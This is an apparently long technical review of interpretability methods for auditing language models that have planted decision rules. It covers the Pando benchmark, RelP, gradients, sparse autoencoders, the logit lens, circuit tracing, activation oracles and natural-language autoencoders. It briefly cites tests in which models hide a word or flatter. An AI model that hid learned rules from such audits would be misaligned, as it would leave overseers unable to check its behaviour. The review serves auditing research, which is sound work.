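A computer finds a gradient by working backwards from the output, multiplying the slopes of successive operations. In a deep network the result can be noisy. Relevance patching (RelP) also works backwards, but replaces some of the slopes with values from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that divides the output among the parts of each layer and is designed to keep the total constant from one layer to the next.

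Normalisation is one case where this can help. Before most operations, the model divides the activations by a measure of their overall size. For a single positive number x, this gives x/|x|, which is always 1, so the slope is zero however much the later layers use the result. RelP treats the divisor as a constant c, which makes the slope 1/c.

It makes a similar change to the activation function, the curve that lets a network learn more than straight-line relationships. GELU, a common choice, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), a number between 0 and 1 that rises with x. At x = −0.75, GELU outputs −0.17, but its slope is close to zero. Holding Φ(x) constant replaces that slope with Φ(−0.75), which is 0.23.

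When the network multiplies two signals, RelP halves the credit for each. For example, if the signals are 3 and 2, the output is 6. Multiplying each signal by the output's slope with respect to that signal gives each a credit of 6, which double-counts the output. RelP gives each a credit of 3, so the credits add up to the output.

Attention brings information from earlier tokens to later ones, and its weights determine how much each token contributes. The calculation holds these weights constant, so it misses any influence a field has by changing them. That may be one reason Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found smaller gains for attention outputs than elsewhere.

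None of these rules removes the failures in the toy examples. In the loan model, the coefficient for the guarantor becomes b/2, which is still zero for an unemployed applicant. A network could build the risk threshold as a difference of two GELUs, such as GELU(r − 70) − GELU(r − 71). At a risk of 90, both values of Φ are practically 1, so the coefficients cancel. RelP reduces the errors that arise from the network's components, but it is still computed at one input.

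Pando also uses RelP differently from RelP's inventors. They start with two prompts, such as a sentence and the same sentence with the names swapped. They multiply the difference in a component's activation by its coefficient to estimate how the output would change if the component had its activation from the second prompt. For one type of layer in GPT-2 Large, these estimates had a correlation of 0.956 with the measured effects, compared with 0.006 for ordinary gradients. Pando instead runs the modified backward pass on each query alone and adds up the token norms by field, so its scores measure sensitivity and do not predict the effect of any particular change.

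In the published example, the model says yes to every used car, and the query is a used white 2016 BMW. Condition, the only attribute that affects the answer, scores highest at 7.85, followed by price at 6.82, year at 4.80 and colour at 0.91. From this query alone, an auditor might reasonably suspect a rule about condition and price, and she would need the other queries and answers to rule out price.

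### Words that resemble the activations

The logit lens applies the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer, as though the model had stopped there. Pando's auditor receives the 50 highest-scoring tokens for each layer and the layer at which the choice between yes and no settles. For the used BMW, the early layers give mostly punctuation. By layer 12, "yes" leads the list, and it also leads in the late layers that Zhong and colleagues show. The auditor already has that answer in her transcript, so she learns when it formed but not which field produced it. The logit lens is better suited to finding a word that the model nearly produces and then suppresses.

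Residual-to-token similarity is the cosine of the angle between an activation and a token embedding, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. In their list of methods, Zhong and colleagues describe their version as scoring the input's tokens against the activations, but in their description of what the auditor reads, it lists the 30 tokens from the whole vocabulary that most resemble the activation at the final position. Both versions measure only resemblance, so in the 3a + 0b model, an activation could strongly resemble "black" even though the colour has no effect.

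### Features and their labels

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so researchers look for more interpretable units. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions d₁, d₂ and so on, and rewrites each activation h as an approximate sum,

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

in which only a few of the strengths f₁, f₂, … differ from zero. Each direction is a feature. For the grammatical task of matching a verb to its subject in a small model, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues found that about 100 such features accounted for most of the performance, whereas about 1,500 neurons accounted for only half. The approximation leaves a remainder, though, and when they removed the remainder from the residual stream, performance fell severely. The model was using information that the dictionary had not captured.

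Zhong and colleagues used Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained on the original Gemma 2 models, so it may have no separate feature for a pattern that appeared only when Zhong and colleagues taught Gemma a decision rule.

The dictionary's features start out unlabeled, so a language model typically reads passages that strongly activate each feature and writes a short description of it. The auditor reads this description, which can be wrong or too general even when the feature is informative.

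Pando's main SAE readout uses gradients to estimate how far each feature pushes the model towards yes or no, and lists the top 20 or so features in each layer with their labels. For the used BMW, the feature with the largest effect in the final layer scores −7.44 and is labelled "terms related to artistic or cultural expressions". The second feature's label concerns legal or structured standards, and the third feature has no description. The score may be accurate, and the top feature may respond to the car's condition in this model, but the auditor can't tell that from a label about art.

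Another version keeps only features whose labels contain relevant keywords, which reduces about 520 features to 137. The remaining labels mention BMW, car models and the condition of items. But this version ranks features by how active they are and how rarely they are active elsewhere, without measuring their effect on the answer. A feature for BMWs will be active for a BMW whether or not the rule depends on the brand. The first version does measure each feature's effect on the answer, but its labels don't identify the fields.

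Circuit tracing could in principle provide both. It uses transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what a block of the network does to its input instead of only describing an activation. This lets researchers trace how one feature influences another through the layers and draw a graph from the input tokens to the output. Each node has a position, a label and an activation strength, and each link has a weight that is positive if one feature promotes the next and negative if it suppresses it. In the 3a + 0b model, a path would lead from "used" to "yes", while the path from "black" would end before the output.

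*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) uses such a graph to study a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 was asked for a sum. A rigged calculator returned 492, but the model reported the correct answer, 491. The graph showed that a feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model read the question, contributed more to the answer than a feature for numbers ending in 92. A list of active features could not have shown this, because both features were active.

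Each graph describes one output on one input, and its weights come from gradients, so a condition that has no effect on that query may leave no path in the graph. Zhong and colleagues also kept only features relevant to the ten fields before they shortened the graph for GPT-5.1. If this filter relied on the labels, it would have removed a mislabelled feature from the middle of a path, and the auditor would have seen a broken path.

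### Descriptions in ordinary language

Two newer tools, neither of them tested in Pando, train a language model to describe activations. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned a copy of the target model to answer questions about the target's activations. The auditor's prompt names the layer the activations come from, holds one placeholder token for each activation, and ends with a question. After the oracle's second layer, the tool adds each activation v to the oracle's own activation h at the matching placeholder:

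h′ = h + ‖h‖ × v/‖v‖.

Dividing v by its length keeps it from overwhelming the oracle, but the oracle then receives the same input for two activations that differ only in length.

Karvonen and colleagues trained their oracles on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about the instructions the target model was following, answering yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that produced the activations. Given activations from a model that had learned to hint at the word "tree" without saying it, an oracle could name the word. But none of the training tasks involved identifying which part of an input caused an answer. If an auditor asks whether religion affected a loan decision, the oracle will probably give a fluent reply, even though it was not trained to distinguish a religion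 the model merely represents from one that changes the decision.

An oracle may also answer by text inversion, reconstructing the nearby text from the activations and reasoning from that. A text-only baseline like Li and colleagues' could do as well on questions that can be answered this way. To discourage text inversion, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) gave the oracle activations from the first part of a model's written reasoning and asked it questions about the next part that were hard to answer from the earlier text alone. The resulting oracle was less vague and invented fewer details, though Bauer and colleagues report that it still invented details frequently.

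When an oracle gives a wrong answer, the fault is hard to locate. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes the information in an activation from the part of it that an oracle can put into words. An oracle's failure to mention something is therefore poor evidence that the activation lacks it. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) argues for first producing a general description of the activation and then answering questions from that description, so that the auditor can check the description. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites safety tests in which about half of the free-text answers were too generic to check.

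An oracle's logits can also contain information that its answers don't show. On a test for flattery, Bauer and colleagues found that one oracle's yes-or-no answers were right only half the time, because it tended to answer "No" to everything. The difference between its logits for "Yes" and "No" still ranked the cases fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.83. For open questions, they recommend asking several times. On the hidden-word task, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. When at least eight of ten answers agreed, 94.3% were right, but this happened in fewer than a fifth of cases.

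A natural-language autoencoder (NLA) does without the question. One model, the verbaliser, turns a single activation h into a text z, and a second, the reconstructor, tries to recover the activation from the text alone. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained the pair to minimise the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²,

where AR(z) is the reconstruction. Their NLAs recovered 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations. As they point out, an auditor using an NLA does not have to know what to ask, and her question cannot suggest an answer to the tool.

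This objective rewards a description for capturing what is large in the activation, which may not be what affects the output. Suppose an activation stores a with strength 1 and b with strength 2, and the model's score is still 3a + 0b. If the reconstructor puts zero in place of whichever feature the text omits, the squared error is 4 for omitting b and 1 for omitting a. A verbaliser that can mention only one of them will learn to mention b, even though b has no effect on the score.

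The objective also does not require the text to be true, or even readable. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both models on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the source passages, because some early runs without this step degenerated into garbled text. The post *how robust are natural language autoencoders* reports that an NLA whose initial descriptions were entirely implausible reconstructed activations nearly as well as one with a normal start, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that any particular sentence is true.

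Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their NLAs often invented details, such as a Korean chronicle that the source text never mentioned, but were more reliable about general themes. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. The researchers could measure this only for claims about the source text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether generality and recurrence also indicate which claims about the model's reasoning are true.

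## Testing whether a readout tracks what decides the output

Researchers who planted a decision rule in a model know which fields decide the answer and which are merely present in the query, so they can check whether a readout scores the two kinds of field differently.

The distinction between what a readout can detect and what decides the output is older than language models. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites experiments on human vision in which researchers could decode an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorised the object. It also cites 2021 work in which language models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require, and a classifier's accuracy at detecting a property was an unreliable guide to how much that property affected the model's behaviour.

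### A test with a planted rule

The test takes four steps:

1. Train many models on the same fields, each with a different rule drawn at random.
2. Establish which fields can change each model's answer.
3. Run the readout on ordinary queries and reduce what it reports to one score per field.
4. Measure how well the scores separate the fields in the rule from the others.

The second step needs some care, because a decision tree may check a car's colour and then give the same answer for black and white cars. To score the fields that auditors named in Pando, Zhong and colleagues gave each field 10,000 new random values while holding the others fixed. They counted a field as relevant if the answer changed more than 1% of the time.

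Using many rules matters even more. Suppose two readouts give these scores on two models:

| Readout | Field | Score when the rule uses condition | Score when the rule uses colour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Condition | 9 | 1 |
| A | Colour | 1 | 9 |
| B | Condition | 9 | 9 |
| B | Colour | 1 | 1 |

Both readouts identify the right field on the first model, but testing them on the second shows that B favours the condition field whatever the rule. A demonstration on a single model is therefore weak evidence that a readout tracks what decides the output.

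### Splitting up the variance

Zhong and colleagues applied the test to 80 car-buying models trained without explanations. They used the five fields with two possible values: brand, colour, drivetrain, interior and condition. They reduced each readout to one score per field. For gradients and RelP, they used the field totals that the auditor also receives. For the logit lens, they took the average logit of the field's name, such as "brand". For the sparse autoencoders, they added up the strengths of all features whose labels mention the field.

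They then asked what explains the differences among the scores. The usual measure is

R² = 1 − (variance left after prediction) / (total variance),

which is 0 if a prediction explains nothing and 1 if it explains everything. They first predicted each score from the identity of the field alone, then added the field's value, and finally added whether the field belonged to the rule. In the toy table, field identity explains none of the variance in A's scores and rule membership explains all of it. For B it is the other way round. Field value would matter for a readout that scored BMWs higher than Toyotas regardless of the rule.

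Identity and value are aspects of task representation, and membership in the rule reflects decision computation. These are the results, with the unexplained share found by subtraction:

| Readout | Field identity | Added by value | Added by rule membership | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | 0.034 | 0.019 | 0.555 | 0.392 |
| Gradient | 0.053 | 0.020 | 0.190 | 0.737 |
| Autoencoder, most active features | 0.102 | 0.007 | 0.021 | 0.870 |
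| Autoencoder, active but otherwise rare features | 0.329 | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.651 |
| Logit lens | 0.468 | 0.002 | 0.023 | 0.507 |
| Autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.994 |

Rule membership explains over half of the variance in RelP's scores and about a fifth of the variance in plain gradients' scores. For the other four readouts, it explains at most 2.3%. Zhong and colleagues conclude that gradients track the computation that decides the output, while most of the other readouts mainly reflect how the model represents the task.

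A value of 0.555 is better than it may look, because even a perfect readout of individual queries could get a lower value. Suppose a quarter of the fields are in the rule, and each of these could change the answer on only half of the queries. A perfect readout would score a field 1 on queries where it could change the answer and 0 on the rest. Rule membership would then explain only 43% of the variance in the scores, because fields in the rule would correctly score 0 on half of the queries.

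Much of the variance in the plain gradient's scores is unexplained. Some of it may come from scale, since one model's scores can be larger than another's across all fields. A few extreme gradients would also inflate the total variance.

The logit lens scores contain little information about the rule, even without their bias towards certain fields. Subtracting the effects of identity and value would leave 53% of the variance, and rule membership accounts for only about 4% of that remainder. Subtracting each field's usual score would therefore not solve the auditor's problem, although the phrase "dominated by task representation" can suggest that it would.

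### Comparing each field with itself

In a separate analysis of all ten fields, Zhong and colleagues removed the bias altogether. For each field, such as price, they tested whether its scores were higher in models whose rule used that field than in models whose rule did not. An AUROC of 0.5 means the scores do no better than guessing.

| Readout | Mean AUROC | Lowest field | Highest field |
|---|---|---|---|
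| RelP | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Logit lens | 0.50 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| Autoencoder, most active features | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.57 |
| Autoencoder, active but otherwise rare features | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 |

The gap between RelP and gradients is much smaller here than in the variance analysis. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so a few extreme values have little effect on it.

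RelP averages 0.95 on the five binary fields and 0.85 on the five numerical ones. Saturation far from a cutoff would produce this pattern. The variance analysis left out the numerical fields, so RelP probably looks better there than it would if they were included.

An auditor's comparison is harder than the one the AUROC measures. The AUROC compares price in one model with price in another, but an auditor has only one model and must compare different fields within it, such as price and colour. The average scores suggest that RelP works fairly well for this. Its lowest average for a field in the rule is 7.7, for seat capacity, and its highest for a field outside the rule is 7.3, for price. Plain gradients have no such gap, as the high scores for irrelevant prices showed.

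The strangest result is the logit lens's AUROC of 0.22 for colour, which means that the logit for "color" was usually lower when the rule used colour. Zhong and colleagues attribute this to a bias from Gemma's original training, but all 80 models started from the same Gemma, so that bias cannot by itself explain a difference between them. Yet the average logit is 0.5 higher when the rule uses colour, which is possible only if some models have unusually high or low logits. Each field is in the rule of only about 20 of the 80 models. If each model counted once, chance would typically shift an AUROC by about 0.07. Chance could therefore explain most of the logit lens's departures from 0.5, though 0.22 is hard to explain that way. The results for RelP and gradients differ from 0.5 by far more than 0.07.

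### A used BMW

The query about the used white 2016 BMW, from a model that says yes to every used car, shows how such scores work in practice. RelP gave condition the highest score, but price came close behind. The averages over the 80 models resolve the doubt:

| Field | RelP score on this query | Average when not in the rule | Average when in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Condition | 7.85 | 2.5 | 9.0 |
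| Price | 6.82 | 7.3 | 15.7 |
| Year | 4.80 | 7.1 | 11.4 |
| Horsepower | 3.74 | 6.9 | 15.7 |
| Interior | 3.08 | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Colour | 0.91 | 1.8 | 10.0 |

Condition's score is about three times its average when the rule ignores condition, while price's score is slightly below its average when the rule ignores price. An auditor of a single deployed model would not have these averages and would need another reference.

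The keyword-filtered autoencoder readout for the same query also contains the right word. In layer 18, a feature labeled "describing condition" scores 40.6, followed by features for the model year (40.3) and car brands (34.4). In layer 23, a feature for the BMW brand scores 101. Someone who already knows the rule will notice "condition" and may think the tool has found the rule.

The same labels appear when condition is irrelevant. In the unfiltered version of this readout, labels mentioned condition an average of 110 times per query when the rule didn't include it and 123 times when it did. They never mentioned colour in either case. An auditor relying on these mentions would suspect every model of using condition and would never suspect one of using colour.

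*Pando: A Controlled Benchmark for Interpretability Methods* describes how easily researchers deceive themselves with such output. Its author repeatedly adjusted prompts until a tool seemed to work on the test examples, then found that the improvement was not statistically significant or that they had focused only on the encouraging part of the output.

### Faulty labels or faulty features

The autoencoder scores can reveal a field's influence only if the field changes the activation of some feature, that feature affects the answer, and the feature's label names the field. If the label doesn't name the field, the score will show nothing even when the feature is informative.

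This matters most for the version that ranks features by gradient. Its labels mention any given field only 0.2 to 0.3 times per query on average, although it lists about 20 features in each of 26 layers. Nearly all its scores are therefore zero, which leaves almost no variation for field identity or rule membership to explain. Task representation does not dominate this readout. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that it avoids the bias towards particular fields, and suggest that the autoencoder's features do not break up the gradient well, but uninformative labels would produce the same result.

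There is direct evidence that the labels often fail to describe a feature's effect on the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) tested labels from Neuronpedia, the online catalogue that also supplied Pando's labels. Gur-Arieh and colleagues amplified a feature while the model wrote short passages, did the same with each of two random features, and asked a language model which of the three sets of passages matched the first feature's label. Guessing would be right a third of the time. For features of Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the standard labels, which are written from texts that activate the feature, led to the right choice 49% of the time, compared with about 55% for labels based on the words the feature promotes.

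In one example, a feature is active on text about business and competition, but amplifying it makes the model write about war. Together, the two descriptions suggest phrases such as "trade war". An auditor with only the usual label would expect amplifying the feature to make the model write about business.

Better labels of this kind might still not help in Pando. A feature that strongly affects the answer will promote "yes" or "no", so a label based on its output would often be something like "affirmative words". The auditor already has the answer and needs to know which field of the query activates the feature in this model. A label written from general text and the original Gemma may not include that information.

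*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, provides the evidence against the features themselves. One part tests whether a chosen set of features carries a specific quantity, such as the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The researchers run the model on one question while replacing those features' values with their values from another question. If the features carry the position, the model should choose the option at the other question's position. The researchers chose the features by training a mask to make these swaps work as often as possible, without using the features' labels.

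Autoencoder features did no better than the plain entries of the activation, which Mueller and colleagues call neurons. In Gemma-2-2B, averaged over layers, swaps for the position of the answer worked 51% of the time with autoencoder features and 63% with neurons. Swaps for the answer itself worked 73% and 84% of the time. In tests on the country, continent and language of a city, the two were within four points of each other. A method that learned its own directions using the known answer did better than both.

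These autoencoders, like Pando's, came from Gemma Scope, so their features do seem to lose something, as the *RelP* experiments also suggested. The training objective is a likely reason. *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (2026) points out that an autoencoder normally learns to minimise squared error, so the scale of each part of an activation affects how much its errors count. Two representations with the same information can therefore yield different features. Simple directions may also be unable to capture some of the relevant quantities. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which covers later entries to MIB, reports substantial improvements from methods that used non-linear functions in training.

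But losing some information would not push an AUROC down to 0.50. In MIB, once the researchers chose features by their effects, those features carried enough of the answer for nearly three-quarters of the swaps to work. The tasks differ, since MIB tests abilities that Gemma already had and Pando tests a rule added later, but faulty labels still seem the likelier explanation for most of the gradient-ranked result.

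Better labels would not fix the two versions that select features by their activity. Suppose two entries of an activation are always equal, and the output depends only on the second. The first entry will correlate perfectly with the output, but changing it alone will have no effect. No number of ordinary queries can reveal this, because the two entries never differ. A single gradient check can, because the output's gradient with respect to the first entry is zero.

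*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) uses this example and reports the same problem in real models. When Gemma-2-9B completed the sentence "In Turkey, people commonly speak", removing the feature that a statistical method ranked highest barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while removing the feature ranked 23rd raised that probability from 35% to 40%.

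For Gemma-2-2B, gradients correctly predicted the direction of such changes in 91% of the cases where there was a change, compared with only 22% for a linear predictor based on the features' activity. The 22% figure makes the linear predictor look worse than it is, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The predictor often predicted no change because it used only the final token, where many of the features were inactive. When the researchers pushed features to five times their highest observed activation, most gradient predictions were off by more than half the size of the actual effect.

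Gradients can therefore measure a feature's effect on the answer, at least for modest changes, so the problem in Pando is probably in the connection between fields and features. Researchers could test this without using labels. For each query, they could calculate the influence of each field's tokens on each feature, multiply it by the feature's influence on the answer, and sum the results by field. If these scores identified the rule about as well as RelP does, the problem would be in the labels. If the AUROC stayed near 0.5, the problem would be in the features. Zhong and colleagues have released their models and code, so the test would mainly require computation.

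Choosing features by their effect on the output would not show what they mean. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites a study where features that seemed to represent reasoning often responded to particular words that accompany it. The paper recommends intervening on features in the task at hand and checking that the autoencoder preserves the signal under study. Otherwise, a researcher might attribute a missing signal to the features she tested when the autoencoder had already discarded it.

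### The logit lens and circuit tracing

The logit lens test is narrow in a different way, because a model that answers yes or no is unlikely to come close to producing the word "brand", even if the brand decides its answer. The average logits ranged from about −10 for fuel economy to about −2 for price, and a field's average changed by less than one point when the rule used that field. The differences between fields may reflect little more than how common the words are.

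The scores therefore show that the logits of field names are a poor guide to the rule. The activations might still contain information about the rule, either under a field's value, such as "used", or in a form that doesn't resemble a word. The auditor who used the standard logit lens in Pando's main comparison did not receive these scores. A variant that added them did no better at prediction, which is consistent with the finding that they contain little information about the rule.

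Zhong and colleagues did not include circuit tracing or the similarity between activations and tokens in either analysis, so it remains unclear why circuit tracing did poorly. Circuit tracing follows influence from the input to the output, so in principle it should resemble RelP more than it resembles the logit lens. Its auditor may have done badly because the graph contained no information about the rule, because the filtering and shortening removed that information, or because GPT-5.1 could not find it in such a long output. Researchers could put circuit tracing through the same test by adding up the strength of all paths from each field to the answer, which would give each field a score without labels or a language model.

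### Planted circuits and steering

The other part of MIB tests methods for finding which connections inside a model carry out a task. One of its tests uses a planted answer, as Pando does. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", using a circuit they had specified in advance. Each method scored every connection, and the AUROC measured how well the scores distinguished connections in the circuit from the rest.

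The best method, a form of Integrated Gradients, reached 0.81, against 0.44 for random scores. This agrees with Pando's finding that gradients can recover a planted cause, but some of the other results fit less well. A method that only compares one component's output with another's input for similarity reached 0.71, about as high as some of the gradient methods. When the researchers scored whole components instead of the connections between them, one gradient method fell to 0.30. Directly measuring the effect of each connection gave only 0.28, perhaps because it was so slow that they ran it on fewer examples.

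This is one small circuit in one model, so the exact order of the methods deserves little weight. Gradient methods beat the similarity method much more clearly on ordinary tasks. In those tests, the researchers kept only the connections a method selected and measured how far the reduced model's behaviour departed from the full model's, so a perfect score is 0. For the same kind of sentence in Gemma-2-2B, the best gradient methods scored 0.03 and 0.04, the similarity method scored 0.75, and random selection scored 0.69.

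MIB therefore broadly agrees with Pando about gradients and the weakness of autoencoder features. It does not test Pando's explanation that field identity dominates the other readouts, because MIB has nothing equivalent to Pando's fields.

Researchers can also test a readout by changing the activations it describes. *Representation Without Control* (2026) argues for combining readout with steering, in which researchers add a direction to the activations and check whether behaviour changes. Steering can show that a model represents a variable but does not use it, even in a model with no planted rule.

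### The effect of the training method

An autoencoder trained on the original Gemma might fail on Pando's models because fine-tuning had altered their activations. To test this, Zhong and colleagues added one part general text to every four parts car-buying examples, hoping to preserve more of the original model. The general text was ordinary web pages in one version and examples of a model following instructions in the other. They trained 60 car-buying models of depths 1 to 3 for each version.

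The table shows how far each auditor's prediction accuracy was above or below the transcript baseline, in percentage points:

| Readout | No added text | Instructions added | Web text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| RelP | +7.3 | +3.3 | +8.6 |
| Autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | +0.5 | −0.5 | +1.7 |
| Logit lens | −0.3 | −1.1 | +4.4 |

Mixing in general text left the autoencoder close to the baseline. The logit lens's gain with web text is an exception to the researchers' statement that everything except gradients stayed near the baseline. That gain may well be due to chance, since the baseline varied between 78.4% and 83.0% across the three versions. The researchers measured only prediction accuracy here, so we don't know whether the mixing made the scores of individual fields more informative.

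A more direct remedy would be to train new autoencoders on the fine-tuned models. *pando a controlled benchmark for interpretability methods* gives cost and fairness as the reasons for not doing so. The fairness concern is that training a tool on relevant cases might give its auditor information about more than the ten answers that everyone else received.

The choice of training method could matter more than mixing suggests. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) built 61 small model organisms with seven training methods and tested several tools on them, including activation oracles and the logit lens. How well the tools worked depended strongly on the training method, the behaviour and the type of model, even after the researchers controlled for how strongly each model showed the behaviour. Tools often worked less well when the researchers planted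 the behaviour during general training instead of adding it afterwards.

Pando's rules all came from fine-tuning a finished model. If fine-tuning usually makes a behaviour easier to detect, the failures in Pando are more likely to carry over to realistic models than the successes of RelP and gradients. The *pando* post also gives more weight to the negative results, for a different reason. Each field in Pando occupies its own few tokens, so adding up their scores gives a sensible score for the field. If a loan model responded to the tone of an applicant's covering letter, an auditor would have no separate set of tokens to add up, and every word in the letter might receive a small score.

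## How much predictions improve, and why auditing stays difficult

RelP and plain gradients give a field a higher score when the model's rule uses it, but an auditor still has to turn those scores into correct predictions. In Pando's main experiment, the auditor was given the model's answers to ten cases, with or without a readout, and predicted its answers to 90 more. The table shows the average accuracy over 240 models in each training setup and the difference from the transcript baseline in percentage points.

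| Added to the ten answers | No explanation | Faithful explanation | Unfaithful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (transcript baseline) | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| RelP | 79.7% (+4.7) | 79.4% (+6.4) | 78.7% (+3.7) |
| Gradient saliency | 77.9% (+2.9) | 75.8% (+2.8) | 77.6% (+2.6) |
| Logit lens | 74.6% (−0.4) | 72.8% (−0.2) | 75.5% (+0.5) |
| Residual-to-token similarity | 74.6% (−0.4) | 73.5% (+0.5) | 75.1% (+0.1) |
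| Autoencoder, features ranked by gradient | 74.9% (−0.1) | 72.0% (−1.0) | 74.9% (−0.1) |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% (−1.7) | 70.7% (−2.3) | 75.5% (+0.5) |

Only the two gradient-based readouts clearly improved on the baseline. With no explanation, the auditor using RelP got about 72 of the 90 predictions right, compared with 67 or 68 for the baseline. RelP's gain was larger in the faithful setup, but a prefill did better, at 81.8%.

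Zhong and colleagues say the gradient-based gains were 2.9 to 4.7 points across all three setups, but that range fits only the no-explanation setup. The full range is 2.6 to 6.4 points. They also say the other white-box tools stayed within about one point of the baseline, but circuit tracing fell 1.7 points below it in one setup and 2.3 points below it in another. Differences of that size could be due to chance.

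Zhong and colleagues' project website lists higher figures, such as 81.7% for RelP and 77.5% for the no-explanation baseline. These match the table if correct predictions include the ten cases whose answers the auditor already has.

### How firm the gains are

In the unfaithful setup, RelP's 90% confidence interval (76.6% to 80.8%) overlaps the baseline's (72.7% to 77.3%). Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the averages is real. Treating the two auditors' results as independent gives a 90% interval of about 0.6 to 6.8 points for their difference. Because both auditors faced the same models, a paired comparison would probably give a narrower interval.

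The gain from plain gradients is less certain within any one setup. The gains range from 2.6 to 2.9 points, and the same calculation gives each a margin of error of about 3.2 points. But the three setups used different models and gave similar results. Their average gain is 2.8 points, with a margin of error of about 1.8.

Zhong and colleagues repeated the experiment on car-buying models trained in two other ways. One group was trained on cases written in the same sentence template, and the other on cases written as lists of fields and values. Three explanation setups for each group gave six more comparisons. RelP beat the baseline in all six, by 1.1 to 6.0 points, and so did plain gradients, by 0.5 to 6.3 points. The logit lens, the similarity readout and the autoencoder never gained more than one point.

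The average gains in these six comparisons were 3.2 points for RelP and 3.0 for plain gradients, so RelP's lead almost disappears. The evidence that gradient-based readouts help is therefore stronger than the evidence that RelP is better than plain gradients.

### Naming the fields and predicting the answer

In the no-explanation setup, RelP raised field F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. This 16.8-point gain is more than three times the gain in accuracy. Field F1 rose by 15.6 points in the faithful setup and 11.4 in the unfaithful one.

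Accuracy rose less because an auditor who knows which fields matter may still not know the cutoffs or how the fields combine. Zhong and colleagues published the full instructions and results for two audits that show these problems. Both audits used a later version of the auditor, which received RelP scores along with prefilled explanations and other aids.

In the first audit, the model decided on fuel economy alone. Among the ten cases, the cars that got a yes had fuel economies of up to 30 miles per gallon, and those that got a no started at 35, so any cutoff between those figures fits the answers. GPT-5.1 chose 32 and got 97% of the remaining cases right. Its field F1 was perfect, so the errors presumably came from the cutoff. With a single numerical field and ten random cases, choosing the midpoint of the gap will misjudge about 5% of new cases on average.

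Deeper trees make cutoffs harder to find, because each question about a number has its own cutoff and the cases are split among more questions. A tree of depth 4 has eight questions at its lowest level, and each case reaches only one of them, so ten cases provide little more than one example per question on average.

In the second audit, the model's rule had depth 3 and used drivetrain, horsepower and colour. The average RelP scores ranked these three fields highest:

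| Field | Average score | In the true rule | In GPT-5.1's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drivetrain | 14.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Horsepower | 12.4 | Yes | No |
| Colour | 7.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Year | 6.3 | No | No |
| Price | 5.1 | No | No |

GPT-5.1 also received a list of one-field rules that a program had derived from the ten answers. The top rule, "horsepower of at least 438", matched 80% of the answers. GPT-5.1 still left out horsepower and wrote that the model answers yes only to white cars with front-wheel drive. Zhong and colleagues attribute the omission to an instruction to start with a simple rule, since two fields already explained most of the ten cases.

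Both fields it named were correct, so its precision was 100%, its recall was 67% and its field F1 was 80%. Its accuracy was 75%. The model outputs yes for half of the test cases, but only about a quarter of the cars are white with front-wheel drive, so a rule this narrow has to get about a quarter of the cases wrong. The readout had pointed to the right fields, but the auditor lost the information when it wrote the rule.

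The instructions in the main experiment also asked for a concise rule and told GPT-5.1 to use Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation. At depth 4 with no explanation, about 81% of the fields that RelP's auditor named were in the rule, but it named only 46% of the rule's fields. The baseline's figures were 50% and 28%. Both auditors named roughly two fields for a rule that used four, and even when both fields are correct, a two-field rule cannot reproduce how the verdict depends on four.

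### Deeper rules

The next table shows the effect of depth in the no-explanation setup. The last column gives the accuracy of an imaginary auditor who knows every question in the tree, including the cutoffs, but not the verdicts at its endings.

| Depth | Baseline accuracy | RelP accuracy | Baseline field F1 | RelP field F1 | Accuracy if the questions are known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.4% | 96.6% (+2.2) | 92.5% | 98.6% (+6.1) | 100% |
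| 2 | 83.9% | 90.4% (+6.5) | 75.5% | 90.2% (+14.7) | 97% |
| 3 | 64.5% | 70.9% (+6.4) | 44.5% | 67.9% (+23.4) | 87% |
| 4 | 57.2% | 60.8% (+3.6) | 34.0% | 56.7% (+22.7) | 74% |

RelP's gain in accuracy is largest at depths 2 and 3. It is smaller at depth 1, where the baseline leaves little room for improvement, and at depth 4, although the gain in field F1 remains high there. Zhong and colleagues say that the gain in field F1 increases with depth, but in their table it is slightly larger at depth 3 than at depth 4.

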